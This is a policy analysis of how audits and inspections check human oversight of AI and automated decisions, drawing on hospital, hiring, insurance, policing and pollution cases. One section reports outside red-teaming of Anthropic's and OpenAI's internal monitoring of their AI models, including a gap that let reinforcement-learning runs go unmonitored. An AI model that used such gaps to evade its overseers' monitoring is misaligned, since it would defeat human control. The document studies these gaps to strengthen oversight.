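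In September 2025, the Joint Commission and its partner, the Coalition for Health AI, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. They ask hospitals to set up governance for AI, protect patients' data and tell patients when AI affects their care. They also ask hospitals to train staff, assess AI tools for risk and bias, monitor the tools' quality after installation and report safety problems confidentially. The partners planned to add playbooks and a voluntary certification.

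The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital can adopt it without anyone checking. The part most relevant to everyday oversight is its advice that hospitals monitor how a tool performs on their own patients for as long as they use it. This monitoring would reveal a decline in a sepsis tool's accuracy, but it would reveal careless review by physicians only if the hospital chose to measure what they did as well as what the tool recommended.

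A certification built on the guidance could turn into a check of policies and committee minutes. The Joint Commission already has a better method, the patient tracer. A surveyor tracing a sepsis patient could look up the AI tool's recommendation, compare when the physician opened the chart with when she accepted the recommendation, and ask her why she agreed. This would add only a few minutes to an ordinary tracer.

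### New York City's hiring law

New York City has run a small test of checking by document through Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the previous year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

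The auditor calculates how often the tool selects or favourably scores people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by that of the most favoured group to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The audit certifies only that someone independent did the calculation. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

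For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for bias audits and notices to candidates. The students found audits from 18 employers, or 4.6 percent, and notices from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law leaves each employer to decide whether its tool falls within the definition. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that believes its recruiters make the real decisions can conclude that this oversight exempts it from an audit, though nobody has checked that the recruiters do more than click through the software's ranking.

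Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance." When an employer's website has no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer has no obligation or is ignoring one. The same problem would affect any audit scheme in which the operator decides whether it is covered.

The State Comptroller then examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law and published the results in December 2025 as *Enforcement of Local Law 144 – Automated Employment Decision Tools*. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. Few people would know to complain, because an applicant who never hears about a tool can't tell that it rejected her. The auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 information line, and operators misdirected 75 percent of them.

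The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. These instances were only potential because the auditors could not always establish whether a company used a covered tool. Even so, the difference shows that a clean finding from a document check depends heavily on how thoroughly the checker looked.

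The law suited checking by document in that the required papers were public and a student could look for them in minutes. But its penalties were low, starting at up to $500 for a first violation. Illinois can fine a developer thousands of times as much for skipping an audit. Its officials should also find it much easier to notice a missing report, because only a handful of companies will qualify, but they will have the same difficulty judging whether a published report is any good.

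### Four levels of assurance

Outside these laws, AI developers have for some years invited evaluators to test their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed this practice as of the end of 2025. Most evaluators could only send queries to a model, as any customer could. Their assessments were one-off "snapshots" that dealt mainly with what a model could do and much less with how the company managed its risks. When evaluators did see private information, the developer had considerable influence over when they worked, what they covered and what they published.

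Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader should place in an audit. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment |
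| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to systems' inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
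| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; several audit teams; short-notice and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues describe Level 1 as the peak of current practice. In an early example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Auditors at this level take most of what the company tells them at face value. They can find that a promised document does not exist or contradicts the company's policy, but they can't tell whether staff do what a document describes.

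By that standard, a hospital tracer can do something that the best routine AI audits of 2025 could not. To do it, a surveyor needs only permission to follow a case and talk to the people involved, not full access to the hospital's systems. Embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff, can do something similar for AI.

Level 2 is the first level at which auditors compare policy with practice. They read escalation logs and release checklists, repeat a sample of the company's own tests and ask staff in several departments how they make decisions. They still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. If a developer steers them towards its best-run team, their report may be accurate about that team but misleading about the company as a whole.

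The paper names two such errors. "Portfolio blindness" occurs when auditors examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and overlook a riskier one, such as an internal tool with wider permissions. "Configuration drift" occurs when the company changes the system after the audit, for example by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. Such changes can make an audit out of date within days or weeks, even if nobody staged anything. A hospital ward's medication routine seldom changes as quickly as software.

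Brundage and colleagues recommended Level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected Level 2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026. They considered Level 3 very difficult at the time and Level 4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

Unannounced inspections appear only at Level 4, where they are meant to catch companies or states trying to cheat. The obstacles to Level 4 are technical, such as the need for hardware that can prove what computations it has run, and unannounced inspections don't depend on solving them. American hospital surveyors have long made surprise visits, and the EU has given its inspectors the legal power to do so. A Level 2 auditor could already make one if its contract allowed it. Such a visit would not expose a determined fraud, but it would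 reduce the preparation effect, which can distort even an honest company's results.

The Illinois act does not mention assurance levels. It requires auditors to assess internal controls across the company, which is closer in scope to Level 2. But an auditor who saw only selected documents in a reading room could not provide Level 2 confidence, however broad the audit's scope. The first reports, due after audits begin in 2028, will show how auditors have interpreted this requirement.

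### The case for document audits

An audit regime would be worse without document audits, which cost relatively little. A few people can read an operator's policies, test results and incident reports in a few weeks, whereas watching reviewers work enough shifts to learn anything takes far longer. A regulator with a small staff can check documents from every operator but could visit only some of them.

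Document checks can also be repeated. If two auditors disagree about a document, a third can read it. The Comptroller's auditors could recheck the department's 32 companies and find what the department had missed because the evidence was mostly on paper or online. They could not have done the same for something like a hospital ward round, which can only be observed as it happens.

Operators also have good reasons to prefer that auditors examine documents. A hospital must protect its patients' privacy, and an AI developer must protect its security and training methods from competitors and thieves. Under the Illinois arrangement, the auditor reads unredacted papers on the developer's premises and the public gets a redacted report, which shows that an auditor can examine secrets without spreading them. Letting outsiders into live systems is riskier than letting them read documents.

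Documents are especially useful for finding missing safeguards. If nobody has written down who may halt a misbehaving model, the auditor has probably found a serious gap without a visit. Auditors can also use documents to find faults in a safeguard's design. These faults affect every day, so finding them protects people even when no auditor is there.

Written commitments are also useful after the audit. If a developer writes that its engineers review every flag within a day, an employee who knows they don't has something specific to report. Illinois protects employees who disclose violations of the act and penalises developers for materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks. Without a published framework, there would be much less to hold developers to.

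Auditors therefore have reason to check documents first and to reject an operator whose documents show a serious gap, but much less reason to trust one whose documents are in order. A missing procedure is fairly strong evidence that the safeguard does not work reliably, but an operator can write a good procedure without changing anybody's conduct, so having one is only weak evidence that the safeguard does work reliably. Records that software generates during the work show conduct directly, but none of the regimes here requires the auditor to draw a random sample of human reviewers' decisions from a complete log of such records.

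| Regime | Notice | Evidence | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act, audits from 2028 | No rule; developer hires the auditor and can agree dates | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, on the premises if the developer insists | Not specified; audits are yearly |
| EU self-assessment | No visit | Provider's own checks of its documents and quality system | Design and development before sale |
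| EU outside assessment | Usually arranged with the provider; some product laws add surprise audits | Quality system, technical documentation, tests, and data or model if needed | Before sale, then periodic audits of the provider |
| EU inspections | May be unannounced | Premises, records and staff's explanations | Whatever the inspectors request; no routine schedule |
| EU code of practice | Follows the developer's release dates | Safety framework, model reports and outside tests of models | Mainly up to release, with later updates |
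| ISO/IEC 42001 | Dates agreed in advance, except in special cases | Policies, records and interviews within a chosen scope | Records up to each audit; at least one audit a year |
| Joint Commission AI guidance | No audit | Hospital's own monitoring | As long as the hospital keeps monitoring |
| New York City hiring law | No visit | Published statistics on the tool's selections | An audit from the past year |
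| Level 1 audit of a developer | Timing agreed with the developer | Tests of one system, selected documents and a few interviews | A few weeks to a few months |

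## How AI oversight runs on ordinary days

Audits seldom examine reviewers' ordinary decisions, so most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from researchers and journalists, and the evidence is thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which looks at software developers who supervise AI agents, points out that most earlier research either gave people artificial checking tasks or discussed oversight in the abstract. The best-known cases from real workplaces are several years old and involve simple scoring or matching programs, but the doctors and officials who had to approve the output were in much the same position as reviewers today.

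### One recommendation, step by step

Suppose the sepsis tool recommends antibiotics for a patient at 2:10 a.m. The recommendation joins a queue on the physician's screen, and the software logs the time. If recommendations arrive faster than she can handle them, she has less time for each. An auditor could see this in the log as long waits followed by a burst of decisions near the end of the shift.

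At 2:31 she opens the recommendation, and the software logs her name and the time. To check it, she reads the patient's chart and lab results, and perhaps visits the patient. The hospital's record system logs which parts of the chart she opens, but it has no record of a bedside visit unless she writes a note. Checking takes longer than any other step, and she can usually skip it without anything going wrong, because most recommendations are right.

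The physician then accepts the recommendation or changes it. The log records her decision, the time and, if the software has a field for one, her reason. If the hospital ranks physicians by speed and requires a form for each change, she has two incentives to accept. The recorded reasons also become less useful if busy physicians always pick the first option on the menu.

A physician who is unsure can escalate the case to a senior colleague, which leaves a message and perhaps a reply in the log. If nobody replies, or the reply comes after she has had to decide, she has less reason to ask next time. A department where physicians have given up asking looks the same in the log as one where they never needed help.

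An engineer who reviews flags at an AI company goes through similar steps. To escalate a flag, he may have to ask a manager to halt a model when the manager's own team is waiting for the model's work.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, argues that a person in the loop is weak evidence of oversight unless that person has the "time, authority, and information" to correct the system. Human reviewers have lacked each of these in practice.

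### Seconds per case at Cigna

In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the largest insurers, a program called PXDX compared patients' diagnoses with a list of approved tests and treatments and flagged claims that did not match. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, cited internal records showing that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

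At that rate, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. At four minutes a claim, she would have needed more than 8,000 hours, roughly four years of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took 10 seconds. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

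Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, but would not give details. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The Hospitalist reported that two members later sued the company in California for failing to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

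The times are strong evidence that doctors did not check individual claims, but they do not show how many denials were wrong. The program may have applied Cigna's rules correctly in nearly every case. ProPublica describes one denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. The patient, a physician, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal, so a count of successful appeals would have missed most wrong denials.

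Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared, and it tracked their speed in more complicated reviews. A later ProPublica article reports that dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for approving expensive treatment in advance and four and a half minutes for deciding on a hospital discharge. Doctors complained that they could not do a good job in four minutes.

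An auditor can find out which targets reviewers work toward without watching them work. If an operator measures its reviewers' speed every month but never their accuracy, the reviewers know their managers will ask about speed.

### Officials and automated scores in Poland and Spain

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020) describes a program that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and filled in an electronic form, and the program calculated a score from the answers. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2 percent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III.

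According to HIIG, the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile, so a counsellor who disagreed with the program had little authority to correct it. A counsellor who left a profile alone may have agreed with it, or may have thought it was wrong but not worth the trouble of changing. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* reports that the ministry also kept the questionnaire, the scores and the reasoning behind them secret, and several times refused to show them to researchers and activists.

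Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer asks her a series of questions and enters the answers, and the program gives a score from no risk to extreme risk. The score determines how the police protect her. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button. Officers can raise the score if they think she is in more danger than it indicates.

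Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers kept the automatic risk score in 95 percent of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential internal audit several times since 2018. The ministry did not accept, so in 2021 Eticas decided to audit the system from outside.

The 95 percent figure is older than that audit. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. Ten years later, officials still gave a figure of about 95 percent to the New York Times, whose investigation The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' habits barely changed in a decade or people kept repeating one old measurement. A national average could also hide stations where officers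 never changed a score.

Workload may matter too. A report in the AI Incident Database found that officers raised the score even less often when they felt overworked. The report's sample was not representative, so this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with people dropping checks first when they are short of time.

The outcomes are disturbing but hard to interpret. According to The Star, about 8 percent of women whom VioGén scored as at negligible risk, and 14 percent of those at low risk, reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low. Perhaps officers should have raised some of those scores. But a low risk is not zero, and judging the 55 cases requires knowing what share of all the women assessed had such scores. If most did, many of the killings would be among them even if the program ranked risks well.

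In January 2025, the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of its domestic violence system after questions about how well it worked (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

### Experiments on catching AI errors

Researchers can put known errors into an AI's advice to test whether reviewers catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions.

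NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the physicians consulted the AI. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the loss on the three with flawed advice was about twice that. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it measured the harm from errors, not whether physicians would have done better without the tool.

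Wrong AI suggestions make even experienced reviewers less accurate, though less so than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

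Warning people about an AI's bias may not help much either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. For each of 12 pairs of applicants, participants chose which one to hire or lend to. Some received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the researchers told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They followed this advice as often as other participants followed advice from an AI that ignored both.

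These participants were not necessarily careless. Their pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance somewhat more accurately (about 91 percent against 85 percent). In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations provide it. A reviewer told only to "use judgement" has no guidance on what to do when fairness and profit conflict.

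People also followed biased advice in a University of Washington hiring experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and when the simulated AI favoured candidates of one race, they tended to favour them too.

People seem to leave many AI errors uncorrected because fixing them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably.

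*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment that distinguished looking up figures from noticing errors in reviews of AI-drafted client briefs. A log showed whether each review included looking up the figures. In the group whose instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3 percent instead of the true 30 percent, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review included a lookup and no wrong figure reached the client.

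Across all groups, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 wrong figures they missed were in reviews where they had not looked up such a line. Skipping checks saved 21 minutes per draft, but the experiment counted each wrong figure as a loss of 600 minutes, so the average loss was 135 minutes. The instructions were given as prompts, and the result may not apply to people on a night shift. The task was also unusually simple, because anyone who looked up the right line would see the mistake.

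Other recent experiments had better results. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of responses from an AI model called AMIE. Cardiologists who oversaw the model usually identified the fabrications, and the combination of cardiologist and model made fewer errors overall. The 6.5 percent includes only fabrications the cardiologists noticed, so it may leave out the most convincing ones.

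*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The tool cited the documents behind its answers. People were more accurate with the tool and took 24 to 34 percent less time, depending on the requirement they were checking. A quick review can therefore be careful, particularly if the software takes the reviewer straight to the evidence.

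Reviewers may do worse at work than in experiments because real errors are usually rarer, and people tend to miss rare things more often. In the experiments, half the suggestions shown to one group in Pakistan were wrong, as were 30 percent of the later mammogram suggestions. *Counting the Bandages* acknowledges that it could not test the effect of rarity. On the other hand, a physician at work can examine the patient and ask a colleague, and she knows that a mistake could kill someone.

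### What an override rate can show

An override rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that reviewers change. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without looking, or that the system is nearly always right.

Suppose the sepsis tool makes 1,000 recommendations in a year and physicians change 10 of them, an override rate of 1 percent. An auditor can't tell from that rate alone whether the oversight works. If the tool made 10 mistakes, the physicians may have caught every one.

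Now suppose specialists review all 1,000 cases and find that 40 recommendations were wrong, an error rate of 4 percent. The physicians' ten overrides could have corrected at most a quarter of these, leaving at least 30 uncorrected. They may have corrected none, because all ten overrides could have been of correct recommendations. In the table, we assume that changing a wrong recommendation corrects it and that changing a correct one makes it wrong.

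| Overrides that corrected a mistake | Overrides that created a mistake | Wrong recommendations accepted | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Without review, there would have been 40 wrong decisions. The physicians improved on that only if more than five of their ten overrides were corrections. To find out, the auditor has to read the ten cases, which might take an afternoon. Reading them would also show how serious the mistakes were. The review would be more valuable than the override rate suggests if ten corrections each prevented a death, or if the 30 missed errors affected only the timing of a routine blood test.

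The 4 percent error rate must be measured on the same cases as the overrides. If the developer measured it in other hospitals before selling the tool, it may be too high or too low for this one. Even if the underlying rate is the same, the number of errors in 1,000 cases could easily vary by chance from about 28 to 52. With 28 errors, at least 18 would still have got through.

A higher override rate is not necessarily better. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues in 15 service companies, which found that managers who overrode job test results more often made worse hires on average. Medical Economics reports that about 75 percent of studies on the subject found that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. If a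 regulator required hospitals to override at least 3 percent of recommendations, hospitals would probably meet the quota, and some patients would lose correct treatment as a result.

Override rates are more useful when compared between physicians or over time. If two physicians handle similar patients and one changes 6 percent of recommendations while the other changes none, at least one of them is probably making mistakes. If the rate falls from 4 to 1 percent in a year without any change in the tool or the patients, the physicians may have stopped checking. An auditor can use either pattern to choose which cases to read, though neither proves there is a problem.

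### Developers' safeguards and what outsiders found

AI developers publish accounts of how they monitor their models, and in 2026 two developers let outsiders look for weaknesses in that monitoring. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, much of which Anthropic had described in a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. He found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's report.

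From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. They had access to the company's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the review began, the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not checked this. A week after the review appeared, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the company's current system of several monitoring layers.

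Even an engineer who carefully investigates every flag can't discover a gap like this, because unmonitored runs don't produce flags. To find the gap, an auditor needs a list of everything the company's models did, from a source other than the monitor.

Both exercises are better evidence than the companies' own descriptions. Anthropic's main claims held up fairly well, while OpenAI's monitoring had left out a whole category of activity. But neither exercise tested how engineers handle flags on an ordinary day. The OpenAI review concentrated on how much of the models' activity the company monitored and whether a model could get around the monitoring. It covered the system only on and before 21 July, not the changes then in progress.

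### Time-stamped records

Much AI oversight happens on a screen, where software can record each step with the time, so an auditor can see how a reviewer handled cases during a night shift months earlier. By contrast, much of the work that keeps patients safe on a hospital ward leaves no record. Nurses do not normally write down when they clean their hands, and researchers had to connect dispensers to Wi-Fi to find out how often staff cleaned their hands when nobody was watching.

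Such records are also more reliable than reviewers' own estimates of how long they spend on a case. *Counting the Bandages* notes that software developers in a METR study were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated how much AI had changed their speed. Reviewers who believe they check everything may be just as mistaken.

Even an accurate time stamp can mislead auditors about how carefully a chart was reviewed. If a chart stayed open for eight minutes, the physician may have read it closely or been called away. If she knows that auditors check the times, she can also open the chart and wait. Very short times are stronger evidence of poor review, since a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can't have read them closely.

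The records also have to be complete. If physicians can order the antibiotics without responding to the recommendation, the log leaves out the cases in which they ignored the tool. If colleagues share a login on a busy night, the log records everyone's decisions under one name. A hospital that keeps its logs for only six months, the minimum under the EU's AI Act, can't show an auditor who comes once a year what happened in the other six months.

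Finally, the records must be unaltered. Operators usually store their own logs, and an administrator may be able to delete an unanswered escalation or change the time of a decision. An auditor can look for gaps in case numbers or compare the log with pharmacy orders, which are kept in a different system. But if the operator controls every copy, the auditor may be unable to detect a careful deletion.

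## When to inspect

Auditors also need to see the work for themselves, because an operator may be able to alter its own logs. They can visit on a fixed date, at random, or in response to an event, or they can stay all year.

Both auditors and operators that want to stage compliance can plan most easily around a fixed date. The Danish trial found no significant difference between announced and unannounced hospital surveys, but its hospitals had little at stake.

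### Random dates

A random survey date is still partly predictable if it has to fall within a window. Suppose a hospital's next survey is equally likely to come at any time from 18 to 36 months after the last one, which is the Joint Commission's stated window. The average gap is 27 months. For the first 18 months, the hospital knows that no survey is coming. After that, the chance of a survey in the next month rises because fewer months remain. After t months without a survey, where t is between 18 and 35, that chance is 1/(36 − t).

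The inspectorate could instead give each hospital the same chance of a survey every month. At 1 in 27 per month, the average gap is still 27 months, but a hospital surveyed last week is as likely to be surveyed in the next month as one that has waited two years.

| Months since the last visit | Chance of a visit next month, random date in the window | Chance of a visit next month, constant chance |
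|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17 | 0% | 3.7% |
| 18 | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| 27 | 11.1% | 3.7% |
| 33 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 35 | 100% | 3.7% |

The drawback of a purely random schedule is very uneven gaps between surveys. About 36 percent of hospitals would have another survey within a year, while 26 percent would wait more than three years and 10 percent more than five. American hospitals must have a survey within 36 months of the last one, so this schedule would break the rules.

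Adding a compulsory survey in month 36 makes the timing predictable again. To keep the average gap at 27 months, the inspectorate would have to cut the monthly chance of a survey to about 1 in 58, and more than half of hospitals would reach the final month knowing that surveyors were about to arrive. The inspectorate would do better to keep the full survey within the legal window and add short visits that are equally likely every month.

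Inspectors can make random visits and still have a steady workload. An inspectorate responsible for 270 operators could draw ten of them each month from the full list, including those it visited the month before. Every operator would then have a 1 in 27 chance of a visit each month.

### How many surprise visits an auditor needs

Suppose oversight runs properly on a share f of days, and an auditor makes k surprise visits on random, unrelated days. The probability that oversight is running properly on every visit is f^k, so the auditor has a 1 − f^k chance of finding at least one lapse. If oversight runs properly on 60 percent of days, four visits give an 87 percent chance of finding one.

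| Share of days on which oversight works | Chance of finding a lapse, 1 visit | 4 visits | 12 visits | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 87% | 99.8% | 6 |
| 80% | 20% | 59% | 93% | 14 |
| 90% | 10% | 34% | 72% | 29 |
| 99% | 1% | 4% | 11% | 299 |

A few surprise visits are therefore likely to catch an operator that neglects its oversight much of the time, but they can easily miss one that slips occasionally. After four clean visits, an inspector can conclude, at the usual 95 percent confidence, only that oversight works on at least 47 percent of days.

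The formula assumes that an auditor who comes on a bad day will notice the lapse. If she has only an even chance of noticing, the 87 percent falls to 59 percent. The observation effect can reduce her chance of noticing. The visits must also include nights and weekends in proportion to their share of the week. If lapses happen only on Sundays and the auditor comes only on weekdays, she will never find one, however many visits she makes. With enough notice, an operator can make sure oversight works on every day the auditor comes, and then extra visits don't help either.

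### When neglect pays

The prospect of inspection can also affect conduct on days when nobody visits. An operator that weighs the costs has a reason to keep up its oversight if:

chance of a visit × chance that the visit detects neglect × penalty > what neglect saves

All the terms must refer to the same period. Suppose an AI developer saves $50,000 a month by leaving its monitor's flags unread. If the chance of a visit is 1 in 27 each month and half of visits would detect the neglect, the penalty has to exceed $2.7 million to deter it. A fine of $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a developer's first failure to follow its own framework, has an expected cost of about $18,500 a month. For that fine to be enough, inspectors would have to visit about every ten months on average.

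Under the survey window of 18 to 36 months, the chance of a visit is zero for the first 18 months. No fine can deter neglect during that time unless the neglect leaves evidence that a later inspector can find. If the developer must keep each month's records for six months, an inspector who arrives at any time in those six months can discover what happened that month, which raises the chance of a relevant visit from about 4 percent to 20 percent. The $1 million fine would then be enough if each neglected month carried its own fine.

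The condition applies best to decisions that someone actually calculates, such as how many engineers to assign to review flags. A physician at the end of a night shift who accepts a recommendation without reading it probably isn't thinking about fines.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

American air pollution data provide some of the best evidence that organisations respond to a known inspection schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of fine particles in outdoor air. When a county exceeds the limit, its factories face expensive controls and the local government can lose federal money for roads. To save money, the EPA lets many monitoring stations sample the air only one day in six, and it used to publish the dates on its website before each year began.

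*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these stations on sampling days and other days. The six-day sampling cycle starts on a different weekday each time, so hardly anything except the monitoring itself should make pollution follow it.

Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on sampling days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. When a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, the gap was over 7 percent. When its air had recently been good, there was almost no gap. The gap disappeared around stations that closed, and it did not appear around stations that sampled every day. This fits the deterrence condition, since polluters made an effort when they faced a penalty and someone was measuring.

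The gap came from cleaner air on sampling days, not from factories shifting their dirtiest work to the days between. As with hospital care in survey weeks, the improvement was real but brief. Local governments may have helped coordinate it. On sampling days, officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 percent more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so can choose when to produce.

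The EPA Office of Inspector General followed up with data from 2014 to 2020. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that pollution near stations that sampled every third day was about 9 percent higher on days when they were off. The result for stations that sampled every sixth day, the kind Zou had studied, was inconclusive. Near daily stations, pollution was about 4 percent higher on days when they were off, which Zou's research would not have predicted. Daily stations go offline for reasons such as maintenance, and the inspector general pointed out that a local agency could schedule maintenance for a day when it expected bad air.

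In a station-by-station check, pollution was significantly worse on offline days at 151 of 423 intermittent stations and at 22 of 609 daily ones. The inspector general did not find deliberate evasion at any particular station. Industry representatives had told the EPA that it would not be worthwhile for a factory to plan around the monitoring schedule. The EPA's air office said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses.

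The EPA nevertheless stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024. That makes evasion harder, but a factory that learns one or two dates can work out the rest if samples still follow a regular pattern.

### Breast implants and announced audits

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier that audited PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit and never discovered the fraud. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the certifier.

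The audits failed partly because of advance notice, but also because the certifier did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested during those years. Invoices could have shown that the company was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that, under the old rules, certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or check business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

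In 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation later reduced this to once every five years. The certifier must not tell the manufacturer its plan for these visits, and must test a sample of the devices or of the production process.

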